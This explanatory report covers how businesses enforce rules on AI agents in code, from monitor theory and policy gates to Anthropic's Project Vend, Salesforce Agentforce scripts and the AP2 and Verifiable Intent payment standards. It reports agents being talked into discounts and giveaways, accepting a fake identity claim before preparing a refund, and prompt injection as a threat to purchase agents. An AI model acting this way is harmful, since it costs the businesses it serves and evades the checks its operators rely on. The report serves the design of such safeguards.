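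The deadline "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, because nothing can repair the violation once someone has waited 61 seconds. A monitor still cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the limit is on the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

Schneider's result also means that a monitor cannot control information flow exactly. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, which a monitor cannot observe. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless runs. FORGE's ban on consequential actions after an agent reads untrusted text was such a rule, which is why it blocked so much ordinary work.

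A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can compute whether the property would be violated. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected the earlier account and made it more precise. Ray's version for agents adds that the guarantee holds only if the predicates are evaluated correctly. A daily cap meets this condition, but a ban on emailing personal information to strangers depends on a fallible judgment about what counts as personal information.

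### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A monitor that can do more than stop a program can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can simulate a series of actions while holding them back. If the series is valid, the monitor then carries out all of the actions. Otherwise, it carries out none. Databases use the same technique for transactions.

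This lets the monitor enforce rules that a run may break temporarily, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The monitor holds each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both. The rule is not a safety property, because a later confirmation can repair the violation.

The method fails when the program needs a real response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Payments can have the same problem. If the agent needs the bank's reference number to write the confirmation, the monitor has to let the payment through first. Ray proves that if a gate must decide on each irreversible action before it happens, it cannot enforce the payment rule without interfering with agents that would have complied.

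Some agent software enforces a weaker rule. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a guard that tracks unfinished duties and stops the agent from ending its task while any remain. "Never finish with a confirmation outstanding" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. But if the agent crashes or never tries to finish, the customer still gets no confirmation.

### Rice's theorem and finite descriptions of actions

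No method can determine, for every agent program, whether it will ever break the refund limit, so a single inspection beforehand cannot always replace checks while the program runs. This follows from a general result that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

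The refund limit shows why. Suppose a checker could read any program and correctly determine whether it would ever pay more than $200. For any calculation, we could write a program that performs it and then pays $500. That program would break the limit exactly when the calculation finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every calculation.

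The theorem means that no checker can reliably vet in advance every script an agent might write. It does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, or building a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, avoids the problem by checking proposed actions instead of programs. In McCann's programming language, a program can perform any calculation but has no command for sending an email or making a payment. It can only produce an "intent", a finite piece of data that names an action, its target, its parameters and its context. Separate code, which McCann calls the governance interpreter, then makes a decision:

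```
G(policy, intent, context) = (decision, record)
decision is one of: allow, deny, escalate
```

The interpreter adds the record to a ledger in which later changes are detectable, and the action goes ahead only if the decision is "allow". Rice's theorem does not apply, because the interpreter never has to predict what a program will do. It only checks things such as whether the number in the amount field is above 500. McCann acknowledges that it is trivial to show that code can do this for finite data. McCann's contribution is a language in which every outside action has to go through this check.

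McCann tested the design on a simulated refund agent. Across 200 requests, the agent produced 847 intents, of which the interpreter allowed 423, denied 312 and escalated 112. Because the ledger recorded every intent, McCann could replay them under a different policy. Raising the refund limit from $500 to $1,000 would have allowed 89 of the 312 denied intents.

Replays like this show how a new rule would treat old proposals, but an agent may propose different things once the decisions change. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a gate. The gate was a small model that judged each call. In 34 tasks an attack succeeded only without the gate, and in five an attack succeeded only with it. Ray takes those five as evidence that blocking an action can change what the agent does next.

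Checking each intent took about half a millisecond, nearly all of it spent writing to the ledger. McCann also used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the interpreter's logic. The proofs assume that the hardware, operating system and other underlying software work correctly. They do not show that the policy is good, and an agent could still carry out a harmful plan made up of individually permitted actions.

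The same kind of problem can return if the rules become too complicated. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can decide in general whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A program can decide this if the counters only go up and the code compares each one only with a fixed limit. Daily caps meet these conditions, so a company can enforce the limits it is most likely to want and still keep its rules analysable.

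### Eight clauses of a refund policy

Suppose the invented retailer publishes a refund policy with these eight clauses:

| Clause | Placement |
|---|---|
| 1. Customers must ask for a refund within 30 days of delivery. | Fully specifiable |
| 2. Total refunds on an item never exceed the price paid for it. | Fully specifiable |
| 3. A member of staff must approve any refund above $200. | Fully specifiable |
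| 4. We pay approved refunds within five working days. | Fully specifiable, but blocking cannot enforce it |
| 5. After 14 days, we refund only faulty items. | Specifiable once someone supplies a fact |
| 6. Returned items must include all their parts. | Specifiable once someone supplies a fact |
| 7. We may refuse refunds to customers who abuse this policy. | Not specifiable |
| 8. We may offer a fair goodwill payment for serious inconvenience. | Not specifiable |

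Clause 1 can be written completely in code, but only after the retailer chooses a time zone, decides whether the day of delivery counts, and specifies what happens when an order arrives in two parcels. These choices require judgment, but a person makes them once, when writing the rule.

Clause 2 needs a fixed definition of "price paid". If a customer buys three mugs for the price of two and returns one, the retailer might refund a third of the total or nothing. Code can apply either definition. The ledger must also include refunds that staff make by phone, or the running total will be too low.

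Approving a refund under clause 3 takes judgment, but code can confirm that an authorised person approved it by checking the staff system's record, not a claim in the chat. As written, the clause lets through two $150 refunds on the same order. To catch those, the retailer needs a running total of refunds for each order.

Clause 4 is an exact rule about records the retailer already has, so code can always work out whether a refund is late. But no gate can guarantee payment on time, for the reason Schneider gives about clocks. Code can start the payment and alert staff on the fourth day, which makes lateness less likely.

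Clause 5 depends on whether the kettle is faulty, and the order record does not contain that fact. Once a technician has tested the kettle, or a model has classified the customer's description, code can apply the clause without further judgment. Clause 6 is similar, but the missing fact is easier to establish. The retailer's database can list the parts that belong to each product, and a warehouse worker can scan what arrived.

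Clause 7 does not belong with them, even if the retailer adds a field called "abusive" and has someone fill it in. A technician can find out whether a kettle leaks without knowing anything about the refund policy, but whoever fills in "abusive" has to decide what the policy means, and so decides the case. The distinction is not always clear, because "faulty" is also open to interpretation when the kettle works but has a scratch.

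The retailer could replace clause 7 with a precise rule, such as refusing refunds after five returns in 90 days. That rule could be fully specified, but it would be a different policy. It would catch an honest customer who orders shoes in several sizes and miss someone who wears one expensive coat to a party and returns it. In a similar example, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* considers a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. The paper suggests replacing it with one that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". It treats such rewrites as a trade-off between the cost of implementation and the remaining risk.

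Clause 8 contains two undefined standards, "fair" and "serious", and the retailer probably wants to keep them flexible. Code can still limit the damage from a bad judgment by allowing only one goodwill payment per order and capping it at $25. A person or a model can then decide within those limits. *Sapien* (2026), which presents another policy engine for agents, uses this arrangement. Its rules can include a narrow yes-or-no question for a model to answer, but a wrong "yes" cannot permit an action that the ordinary code forbids.

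## How do sellers keep prices and customer-service rules out of the model's hands?

A seller can stop a language model from setting prices by storing every price in advance and having code calculate the bill. The model only chooses which stored price applies. The most detailed account of this arrangement in daily use comes from a city-owned tourism company. In the orders that researchers could test, its system never invented a price, but it chose the wrong one for about one product in seven. Staff also had to edit the list of items on almost half of the orders.

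### Pricing a tour from a chat screenshot

*Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used by a company that sells cable-car rides, cruises, hotel rooms and other services across seven scenic areas. The company has more than 1,000 pricing policies in force. Between July and December 2025, it used the system to process 3,960 orders, 97% of which arrived as screenshots of chat messages. The messages often use nicknames for places and leave out dates.

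A conventional rules engine works poorly for this business because new policies keep adding conditions that nobody planned for, and each one can require a new database field, new rule code and a new box on the order form. The tourism system instead stores the conditions in ordinary language and uses a model to match them to the order.

The work starts before any order arrives. A model reads each policy document and turns it into a condition tree, a set of branching conditions with prices at the ends. The model may refer only to items in a catalogue that staff maintain. Each path through the tree leads to exactly one price and one billing unit, so once someone or something has chosen the path, no decision about the price remains. An invented example might look like this:

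```
Cruise and cable car (travel agencies, July and August)
  30 people or more
    school trip       -> 90 yuan per person
    any other group   -> 110 yuan per person
  fewer than 30       -> 130 yuan per person
```

Suppose a travel agency sends a screenshot asking for the boat and the cable car for 34 pupils on 12 July. The system handles the order in five steps:

1. A model extracts the date, group size, customer and requested items into a form that staff can correct.
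2. Code lists every combination of products that covers the requested items exactly. Here it finds the bundle and the two separate tickets.
3. Code discards policies that do not apply on that date or to that type of customer.
4. A model selects one path through a remaining tree and points to the words in the order that support its choice.
5. Code multiplies the stored price by the quantity, which gives 34 × 90 = 3,060 yuan.

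If the model chose "any other group" in the fourth step, the code would still multiply correctly and bill the agency 3,740 yuan. Choosing the path requires interpreting meaning, and the arithmetic that follows cannot correct a wrong choice.

A new tree must pass six automatic checks before the system uses it on an order. The checks test whether the tree is complete, its billing units are compatible, its prices are plausible, its names match the catalogue, its conditions follow a fixed format, and its rules do not contradict each other for the same customers and dates. If a tree fails any check, the system blocks it and sends it to a person. Managers can read, edit and publish trees without a programmer, which cut the time to add a policy from about 20 minutes to about one.

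A model copies the prices from the policy document into the tree, and these checks could miss a copying error. If the model copied 90 yuan as 80, the tree would probably pass all six checks, since both prices are plausible. Unless a manager spotted the error, every later school trip would get the wrong bill.

### What "zero fatal errors" counts

Staff can override the system at several points, and Zhang and colleagues counted how often each kind of correction was necessary:

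| What the operator changes | How often orders or prices needed it |
|---|---|
| The items on the order | 1,842 of 3,842 screenshot orders (47.9%) |
| The bundle of products | 108 of 3,842 screenshot orders (2.8%) |
| The policy tree | 107 of the 1,892 orders with neither change above (5.7%) |
| The path within a tree | 384 of 2,598 product prices in a filtered sample (14.8%) |

The main result Zhang and colleagues report is that the system made no fatal pricing errors across 2,598 product prices. A fatal error here means an invalid billing unit, a total that does not match its parts, or a price with no verified entry in a tree. However, 384 of those prices were still wrong because the model had chosen the wrong path. Billing the school trip at 110 yuan would not count as fatal, because 110 yuan is a real price in the tree.

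Like Agent-C's 100% compliance, the count of zero mostly follows from the design, since code copies the price from the tree and does the sum. The count is little evidence of whether customers received the right price.

The 2,598 prices also come from the easier orders. The researchers removed every order on which staff had changed the items, the bundle or the policy tree, then removed those whose dates or group sizes did not match the company's records. That left 1,349 orders, about 35% of the screenshots. They counted a price as correct if it matched any price logged for that product on that order. If the log holds whatever an operator approved, a mistake the operator missed would count as correct.

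No model could have avoided some of the wrong choices using the message alone. A discount might depend on a military ID or a local employment certificate that the order never mentioned. Other such errors came from garbled text in the screenshots.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the item edits in 47.9% of orders to tour coordinators, who often leave items out or change the itinerary after ordering. That is plausible, but operators also edit items to fix the model's misreadings, and the published figures do not separate the two kinds of edit.

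The company cut its order-management team from 15–20 people to three. Handling time fell from about ten minutes per order to under two, although the paper elsewhere gives an average of about three minutes, including an operator's confirmation. The time saved is too small to explain the staff cut, because 3,960 orders at ten minutes each take 660 hours, which is less than one full-time job over six months. The team must have had other work, or something else changed at the same time. The study covers a single company and has no comparison group.

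The design may also become harder to run. Staff group similar policies into shared trees, and Zhang and colleagues expect this manual grouping to cause more ambiguous matches as the number of policies grows.

### A shop where the model set the prices

Anthropic tried the opposite arrangement in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of the experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. People from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, did the physical work.

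The shop lost money, most sharply on metal cubes. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without researching costs, bought a large batch of cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. Customers also persuaded it to give them discount codes, lower prices than it had already quoted, and free items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

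Code could have stopped the sales below cost with one comparison, `price >= unit_cost`. For an item the shop had not yet bought, code could have required a supplier's quote before Claudius named a price. Neither check would have helped with missed opportunities. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

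Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic and Andon Labs added several procedures, but few of them were hard limits:

| Change | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Research the price and delivery time before quoting | An instruction to the model |
| Show what the shop had paid for each item | Information for the model |
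| Collect payment before ordering | A tool for creating payment links |
| Have a person check purchases | The model had no access to a payment interface |
| Have a "CEO" approve financial decisions | A second AI agent |

The shop did much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required research before each quote one of the most useful changes. This research tended to raise prices and lengthen the promised wait times, which made both more realistic.

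The CEO agent was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full revenue from a sale. Claudius and its CEO ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

The second phase cannot show how much the procedures achieved on their own, because the models, prompts and tools changed too, and the employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Both agents remained easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

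Later shops run by models have had trouble with rules too. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an AI that manages a San Francisco shop. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. Code that compared the shift log with the policy would have applied the policy without a reminder. Better rules would not fix every problem, however. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running the model often costs as much as the day's revenue or more.

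### Bargaining with a formula

Code can protect prices even when the seller bargains, though Claudius's discounts might suggest otherwise. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) presents a system that bargains for a freight broker, who wants to pay a haulage company as little as possible. A formula calculates each of the broker's offers and never lowers an earlier one. The model only translates between the formula's numbers and ordinary language.

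In 115,125 experimental negotiations, the broker never went back on an offer, as the formula guarantees. The formula performed as well as a 20-billion-parameter model that set its own offers, and it cost almost nothing to run. The experiments do not show how real haulage companies would respond.

### Why Salesforce added scripts to its agents

Salesforce sells Agentforce, which other companies use to build customer-service agents. Salesforce has published several explanations of why it moved rules out of prompts and into scripts. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, but they describe specific failures.

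In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui recalls an early 2025 test of an agent that was supposed to verify customers before refunding them. An engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. Salesforce then moved verification into code, so the refund step cannot run until a verification function reports success. Mui does not give error rates from before and after the change.

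Agents also strayed from their tasks. In an earlier interview, *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui gives the example of a house builder's agent that helps people fill in an enquiry form. If a customer asked about the weather in Austin, the agent could fail to return to the form. Engineers kept adding instructions to the prompt to try to make the agent's behaviour consistent, a habit Mui calls "doom-prompting". Ordinary decision trees were a poor alternative because they became hard to maintain as products changed.

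In the older version of Agentforce, the model chose every step during the conversation. According to a Salesforce guide for software architects, the same request could therefore lead to different steps on different runs, and a company could not show an auditor that the agent had followed a set process. Even a simple exchange needed at least three calls to the model.

The new version, generally available since February 2026, includes a language called Agent Script. A developer writes some instructions as logic, which runs as code, and others as prompts, which the model interprets. Code can also hide an action from the model until a condition holds. In simplified form, the guide's example of a bank transfer works like this:

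```
execute_transfer: available when validation_passed is true
```

Code sets `validation_passed` to true only after checking that the customer has supplied both accounts and a positive amount within the transfer limit. Until then, the model's list of tools does not include the transfer, so the model cannot call it. If the amount is too high, the model explains options such as splitting the transfer, but it cannot change the limit.

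Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set `validation_passed` itself, because whether the gate opened would then depend on how the conversation went.

The guide also describes a case in which checks written in code don't run. Developers can place checks in a block that runs after the model has responded, and Salesforce recommends treating this block as a layer of guardrails. But if a developer has marked an action's result as suitable to show directly to the customer, the platform leaves the loop as soon as the model decides to show it, and skips the block. Such a check does not meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always run. Salesforce advises developers to move essential checks to the start of the next stage. This works for housekeeping tasks, but it is too late for a check that should have stopped the action.

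Salesforce found that strict rules could also be wrong. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a service agent whose instruction to be helpful was so broad that it recommended competitors' software. The company then banned the agent from ever mentioning another company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the ban with an instruction to serve the customer's interests while remaining a Salesforce employee, which leaves the judgment to the model. Code can reliably detect a competitor's name, but the name alone doesn't show whether the agent is recommending the product or giving technical help.

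Salesforce's public position on language models has been less settled than its product guides suggest. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was retreating from LLMs and said its use of them had become more intentional.

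### When a rule informs the model instead of deciding

Some sellers let code apply a rule but leave the final answer to the model. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a live customer-service system that works this way. Code compares the customer's records with business rules and passes any matches to the model, along with relevant help articles. The model then chooses whether to answer, ask a question or hand the customer to a person. Code still controls a few limits, including how many times the model may ask for clarification and when a person must take over.

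Wu and colleagues chose this design because systems that return an answer whenever a rule matches react too often to unreliable data. If an out-of-date field triggers a rule that doesn't fit the customer's question, the model can ignore the rule. But it can also ignore a rule that should have applied. That may be acceptable when the output is a help article, but this design would be a poor way to enforce a refund limit.

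After launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of a sample of the new system's sessions accurate, compared with 79.00% for the system it replaced. The study did not fully evaluate the rules, and they may have contributed little to the improvement because the new system also searched for help articles differently.

Online marketplaces in China use firmer limits for refunds. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), a study of merchants and platform workers, describes platforms that settle many claims automatically and send high-risk ones, including requests for a refund without a return, to people. One participant mentioned a threshold of 20 yuan for such requests, which limits the loss from each wrong automatic decision. Accounts with unusually frequent refunds also go to manual review.

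### A field experiment on Taobao

The strongest evidence on how customers respond comes from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. Of 647 customer-service workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that handled standardised enquiries, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The agent identified the problem, asked follow-up questions and applied the company's standard procedures, which are decision trees with prewritten replies and recommended actions. The human workers used the same procedures. Monitoring software passed a chat to the supervising worker when it detected a frustrated customer or a request beyond the agent's abilities.

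Chats of the kind the agent could handle became about 15% shorter. Customers' ratings of them fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, while the share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week did not change significantly. The results varied with how each chat ended, compared with similar chats that people handled from start to finish:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Rating |
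|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | 0.858 lower |
| Software flagged a request beyond the agent | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | 0.928 lower |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.524 lower |

The durations are the study's logarithmic estimates converted to ordinary percentages, so they differ from the figures in the paper's text, which gives 64.6% for the first row.

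Escalation worked well when the agent had reached the limit of its abilities, but badly when the customer was already annoyed, because workers then sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Customers also gave low ratings to chats that the agent finished alone, even though they were no more likely to return with the same problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's style of communication lowered those ratings.

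The experiment compares a supervised agent with people who followed the same procedures, so it does not test whether rules work better in code. The language model also made the system's decisions, so the procedures may have guided the agent without strictly limiting it.

In one transcript from the study, following a standard procedure led to a wrong answer. A customer had paid 653 yuan but received a refund of only 598. The agent applied the procedure, found that the refund had gone through, and told the customer there was no problem. A worker took over, discovered that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid back the rest.

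## How can a payment system check that an agent bought what the user wanted?

A payment system can check that an agent's purchase stayed within limits the user approved, such as a maximum price, a named shop and a list of acceptable products. It can't check whether the agent understood the request when it drew up that list. Two draft standards, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) from Google and Verifiable Intent from Mastercard, turn the user's limits into signed records that code can test. Both leave the agent to interpret words like "warm" in the user's request.

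A retailer that runs its own agent can keep the rules and the payments in one system, but an agent that shops for a customer has to deal with other companies' systems. The shop and the bank have no reason to trust that agent, and card payments are designed on the assumption that a person presses "buy". Google announced AP2 in September 2025 to address these problems, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still listed version 0.2 as current in late August 2026.

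### Five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. One company may fill several of them.

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | Finds products, fills the basket and makes the purchase |
| Trusted Surface | Shows the user what they are about to authorise and obtains their consent |
| Merchant | Sets the prices, signs the basket and checks that the agent may buy these items |
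| Credential Provider | Checks that the agent may pay, then supplies the means of payment (a digital wallet, for example) |
| Merchant Payment Processor | Checks that the payment belongs to this basket, then processes it |

The Shopping Agent is normally a language model. The Merchant, the Credential Provider and the Payment Processor may use models to communicate, but the Trusted Surface must be ordinary software. Validation by any role "MUST happen in deterministic code". A shop could therefore use a sales agent to chat with the customer's agent, as long as deterministic code decides whether to accept the purchase.

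This requirement follows from AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, which assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection and treats every language model in the transaction, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker.

### Purchases with and without the user

AP2 uses signed records called mandates. A digital signature lets anyone check which key signed a record and whether the record has changed since. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the Merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the Credential Provider, the Payment Processor and sometimes the card network.

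The Merchant signs the final basket, and the final version of each mandate contains the basket's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the basket. Someone who stole a Payment Mandate therefore could not use it to pay for different goods.

In a direct purchase, the user sees the final basket on the Trusted Surface and approves both mandates. Because the user decides what to buy after the agent searches, an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose.

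In an autonomous purchase, the user approves limits in advance and the agent chooses within them. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which contain constraints instead of a final basket.
2. The Trusted Surface shows them to the user, who confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. The signed mandates name the agent's key, so no other agent can use them.
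3. The user leaves. The agent later fills a basket, and the Merchant signs it.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket and presents them together with the open ones.
5. Code at the Credential Provider tests the payment constraints and releases a payment token if they all hold. Code at the Merchant tests the checkout constraints, and the Payment Processor confirms that the payment matches the basket.

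A compromised agent might try to use one open mandate to buy two baskets. AP2 forbids the agent from trying again until it receives a signed rejection of its first attempt, but this relies on the one participant that AP2 treats as untrusted. The documentation suggests a better arrangement, in which ordinary code holds the agent's key and checks each closed mandate before signing it. Credential Providers and card networks may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

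### The constraints that code can test

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two types of constraint, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight more:

| Constraint | What the code tests |
|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The shop is on the user's list |
| Line items | The basket contains the right quantity of products from the approved list, and nothing else |
| Amount range | The payment is between the minimum and maximum, in the stated currency |
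| Budget | This payment plus earlier ones under the same mandate does not exceed the total |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the agent has not used up its allowed number |
| Allowed payees | The recipient of the money is on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The company that starts the payment is on the list |
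| Execution date | The payment date falls within the permitted period |
| Reference | The payment belongs to a basket approved under the linked Checkout Mandate |

Most of these constraints are thresholds and list checks. The line-items constraint comes closest to checking what the user wanted. In AP2's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, in either a red or a blue style, and one pair of socks. Red shoes with the socks pass, but both styles of shoe together fail, as do red shoes without socks. The code checks this by comparing product identifiers, which requires no understanding of the products themselves.

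### Why a new constraint needs a schema and an algorithm

Anyone can add a constraint to AP2, but they have to give it a unique name, a data schema and an evaluation algorithm. The user's wallet, the shop and the payment processor may all run different software, so they can get the same result only if they use the same definitions of what each field contains and what counts as passing.

AP2 has no constraint for delivery dates, for example. A `deliver_by` constraint would need a schema with a date and a time zone. Its algorithm would have to specify whether to compare that date with the shop's earliest or latest delivery estimate, and what to do if the shop gives none. Otherwise, if the deadline was Friday and the estimate was "Thursday to Monday", one shop might accept the order while another rejected it.

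AP2's draft contains a mistake of this kind. The schema for the amount range requires a whole number of cents, but the example beneath it sets the maximum at 100.50. Code that follows the schema would reject that value. More lenient code might read it as $100.50 or as about one dollar. The schema for the budget does not state a unit.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a verifier to treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed. This is the safe choice, because a shop with old software would otherwise ignore the user's newest limits. But it also means a new constraint will block purchases at every shop that has not yet added support for it.

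People outside the two companies have started to propose additions. Borthwick and Msebenzi have drafted common rules for a family of constraints about the state of a market or a wallet. They leave the details of each constraint to its own specification.

### What Verifiable Intent enforces and what it only records

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and published it in March 2026. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, presents it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026) as a way to know that an agent is doing exactly what the user asked and nothing more.

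According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the introduction to draft version 0.1 of the specification, code checks amounts, payees and merchants at the time of purchase. Descriptive fields, such as product name, brand, colour and size, only "provide informational context". If a user asks for a medium blue jacket and the agent buys a large red one, the signed record may show the difference, but the descriptive fields won't stop the payment.

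A list of allowed products can partly make up for this. Shops often give each colour and size its own identifier, so a mandate that lists only the blue medium jacket's identifier would exclude the large red one. Verifiable Intent includes allowed line items among the limits that the user's signature protects.

The signatures form a chain. The card provider first vouches for the user's key in a credential that lasts about a year. The user's key then signs the limits, which last between 24 hours and 30 days for an autonomous purchase. Finally, the agent's key signs the purchase in records that expire after about five minutes. The merchant and the payment network receive separate records, so each sees only the details it needs.

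AP2 and Verifiable Intent are meant to work together. Google and Mastercard have contributed both for standardisation to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. Nishant Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 coordinates the participants and Verifiable Intent supplies the evidence.

### A warm waterproof jacket under $150 by Friday

Suppose that on Monday a user asks an agent for "a warm waterproof jacket under $150 by Friday". The agent searches an outdoor shop and drafts mandates under AP2:

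| Part of the request | What goes into the mandates | What the agent has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| "jacket" | One item from a list of three product identifiers | Which products belong on the list |
| "warm" | Nothing | How warm the user needs it to be |
| "waterproof" | Nothing | Whether "water-resistant" is good enough |
| "under $150" | A maximum payment of 14,999 cents | Whether the limit includes tax and delivery |
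| "by Friday" | Payment no later than Wednesday | Whether the jacket will arrive in time |

The user did not mention a size, so the agent also has to ask or take one from an earlier order.

The user glances at the three jackets and approves the mandates. On Wednesday the agent buys the second one for $139, including delivery. The shop and product are on the approved lists, the quantity is one, the amount is below the maximum and the payment is on time, so every check passes. The jacket arrives the following Tuesday. It has a thin lining, and rain soaks through it. The agent had treated "water-resistant" as waterproof and read a delivery time of two to five working days as two.

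The constraints can also block a good purchase. If the shop cut the price of a better jacket to $120 on Wednesday morning, the agent could not buy it under the same mandate, because that jacket's identifier is not on the list.

The user's best chance to catch the mistakes is on Monday, before approving the mandates. AP2's documentation requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy. But in an autonomous purchase, the agent also writes the content the Trusted Surface displays. Each product in the list has an identifier and a title, and the matching rule uses only the identifier. If the agent writes "waterproof parka" beside the identifier of the water-resistant jacket, the jacket will match even though the user approved a parka. In a direct purchase, the product details come from the basket that the Merchant signed, so the user has a better chance of noticing the problem.

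More constraints would help with some of this. A `deliver_by` constraint could enforce the Friday deadline, though it would depend on the shop's delivery estimate. Shops could publish a laboratory rating for waterproofing, and the user could set a minimum. Warmth is harder to reduce to one number, since it also depends on the weather and what the person wears underneath.

In a similar example from AP2's documentation, a user wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Code can enforce the $1,000 limit, but the agent has to decide which seats are close.

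In the jacket example, the limits still restrict even an agent under an attacker's control to spending at most $149.99 on one of three jackets from one shop, provided someone enforces the rule against using the mandate twice.

### When the user has to decide

AP2 has several ways to bring the user back into an autonomous purchase. A verifier returns an `unresolved_constraint` error if it does not recognise a constraint or can't tell whether the basket meets it. The agent can then ask the user to approve the final basket, which turns the purchase into a direct one. A Merchant can also require the user's confirmation if it is unsure that it can meet the request, for instance because the user did not name a specific product. Banks and other participants can require further proof of identity through existing card-security checks.

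When a basket clearly breaks a constraint, the verifier rejects it with an error that ends the attempt. AP2 does not treat that error as a reason to ask the user.

None of these mechanisms would have caught the problem with the jacket. The verifiers recognised every constraint and found that the basket met them all, and the mandates named specific products. Only the agent could have detected that "waterproof" was in doubt, and it failed to do so.

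### What the signed records prove in a dispute

Suppose the user then disputes the $139 payment. The reviewer recalculates the basket's hash, repeats the Merchant's and Payment Processor's checks, and confirms that both receipts match their mandates. If all of this checks out, the records show what the shop offered, which limits the user's side signed, and which basket the payment was for. The shop can prove that the jacket was on the approved list.

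The records do not prove that the user asked for something waterproof, because neither mandate has a standard field for the original request. But if the product is listed as a "waterproof parka" in the open mandate and a "water-resistant jacket" in the shop's signed basket, a reviewer could still see that the agent mislabelled it.

Neither standard settles who should then pay. AP2 leaves out procedures for resolving disputes and rules for storing and retrieving records, and Verifiable Intent also excludes dispute resolution. According to its documentation, AP2 is meant only to supply evidence that payment networks can use when they decide who is liable.

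The strength of the evidence also depends on who signed. Under AP2, either the user signs with a digital credential from an issuer that the verifier trusts, or the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user consents. The company's signature proves only that the company vouches for the user's consent, and the company may be a party to the dispute. AP2 requires the company to prevent the agent from accessing the key.

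### Drafts, pilots and routine payments

Autonomous purchases under these standards are not yet routine in card payments. AP2 and Verifiable Intent are still drafts, and AP2's sample purchases use mock payment providers. Mastercard planned to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its service for payments by agents, within months of the March launch.

*The Attestation*, a post on the software site DEV Community, reports that the bank Santander completed Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent in March 2026. The payment shows that the technology can work, but it was a pilot.

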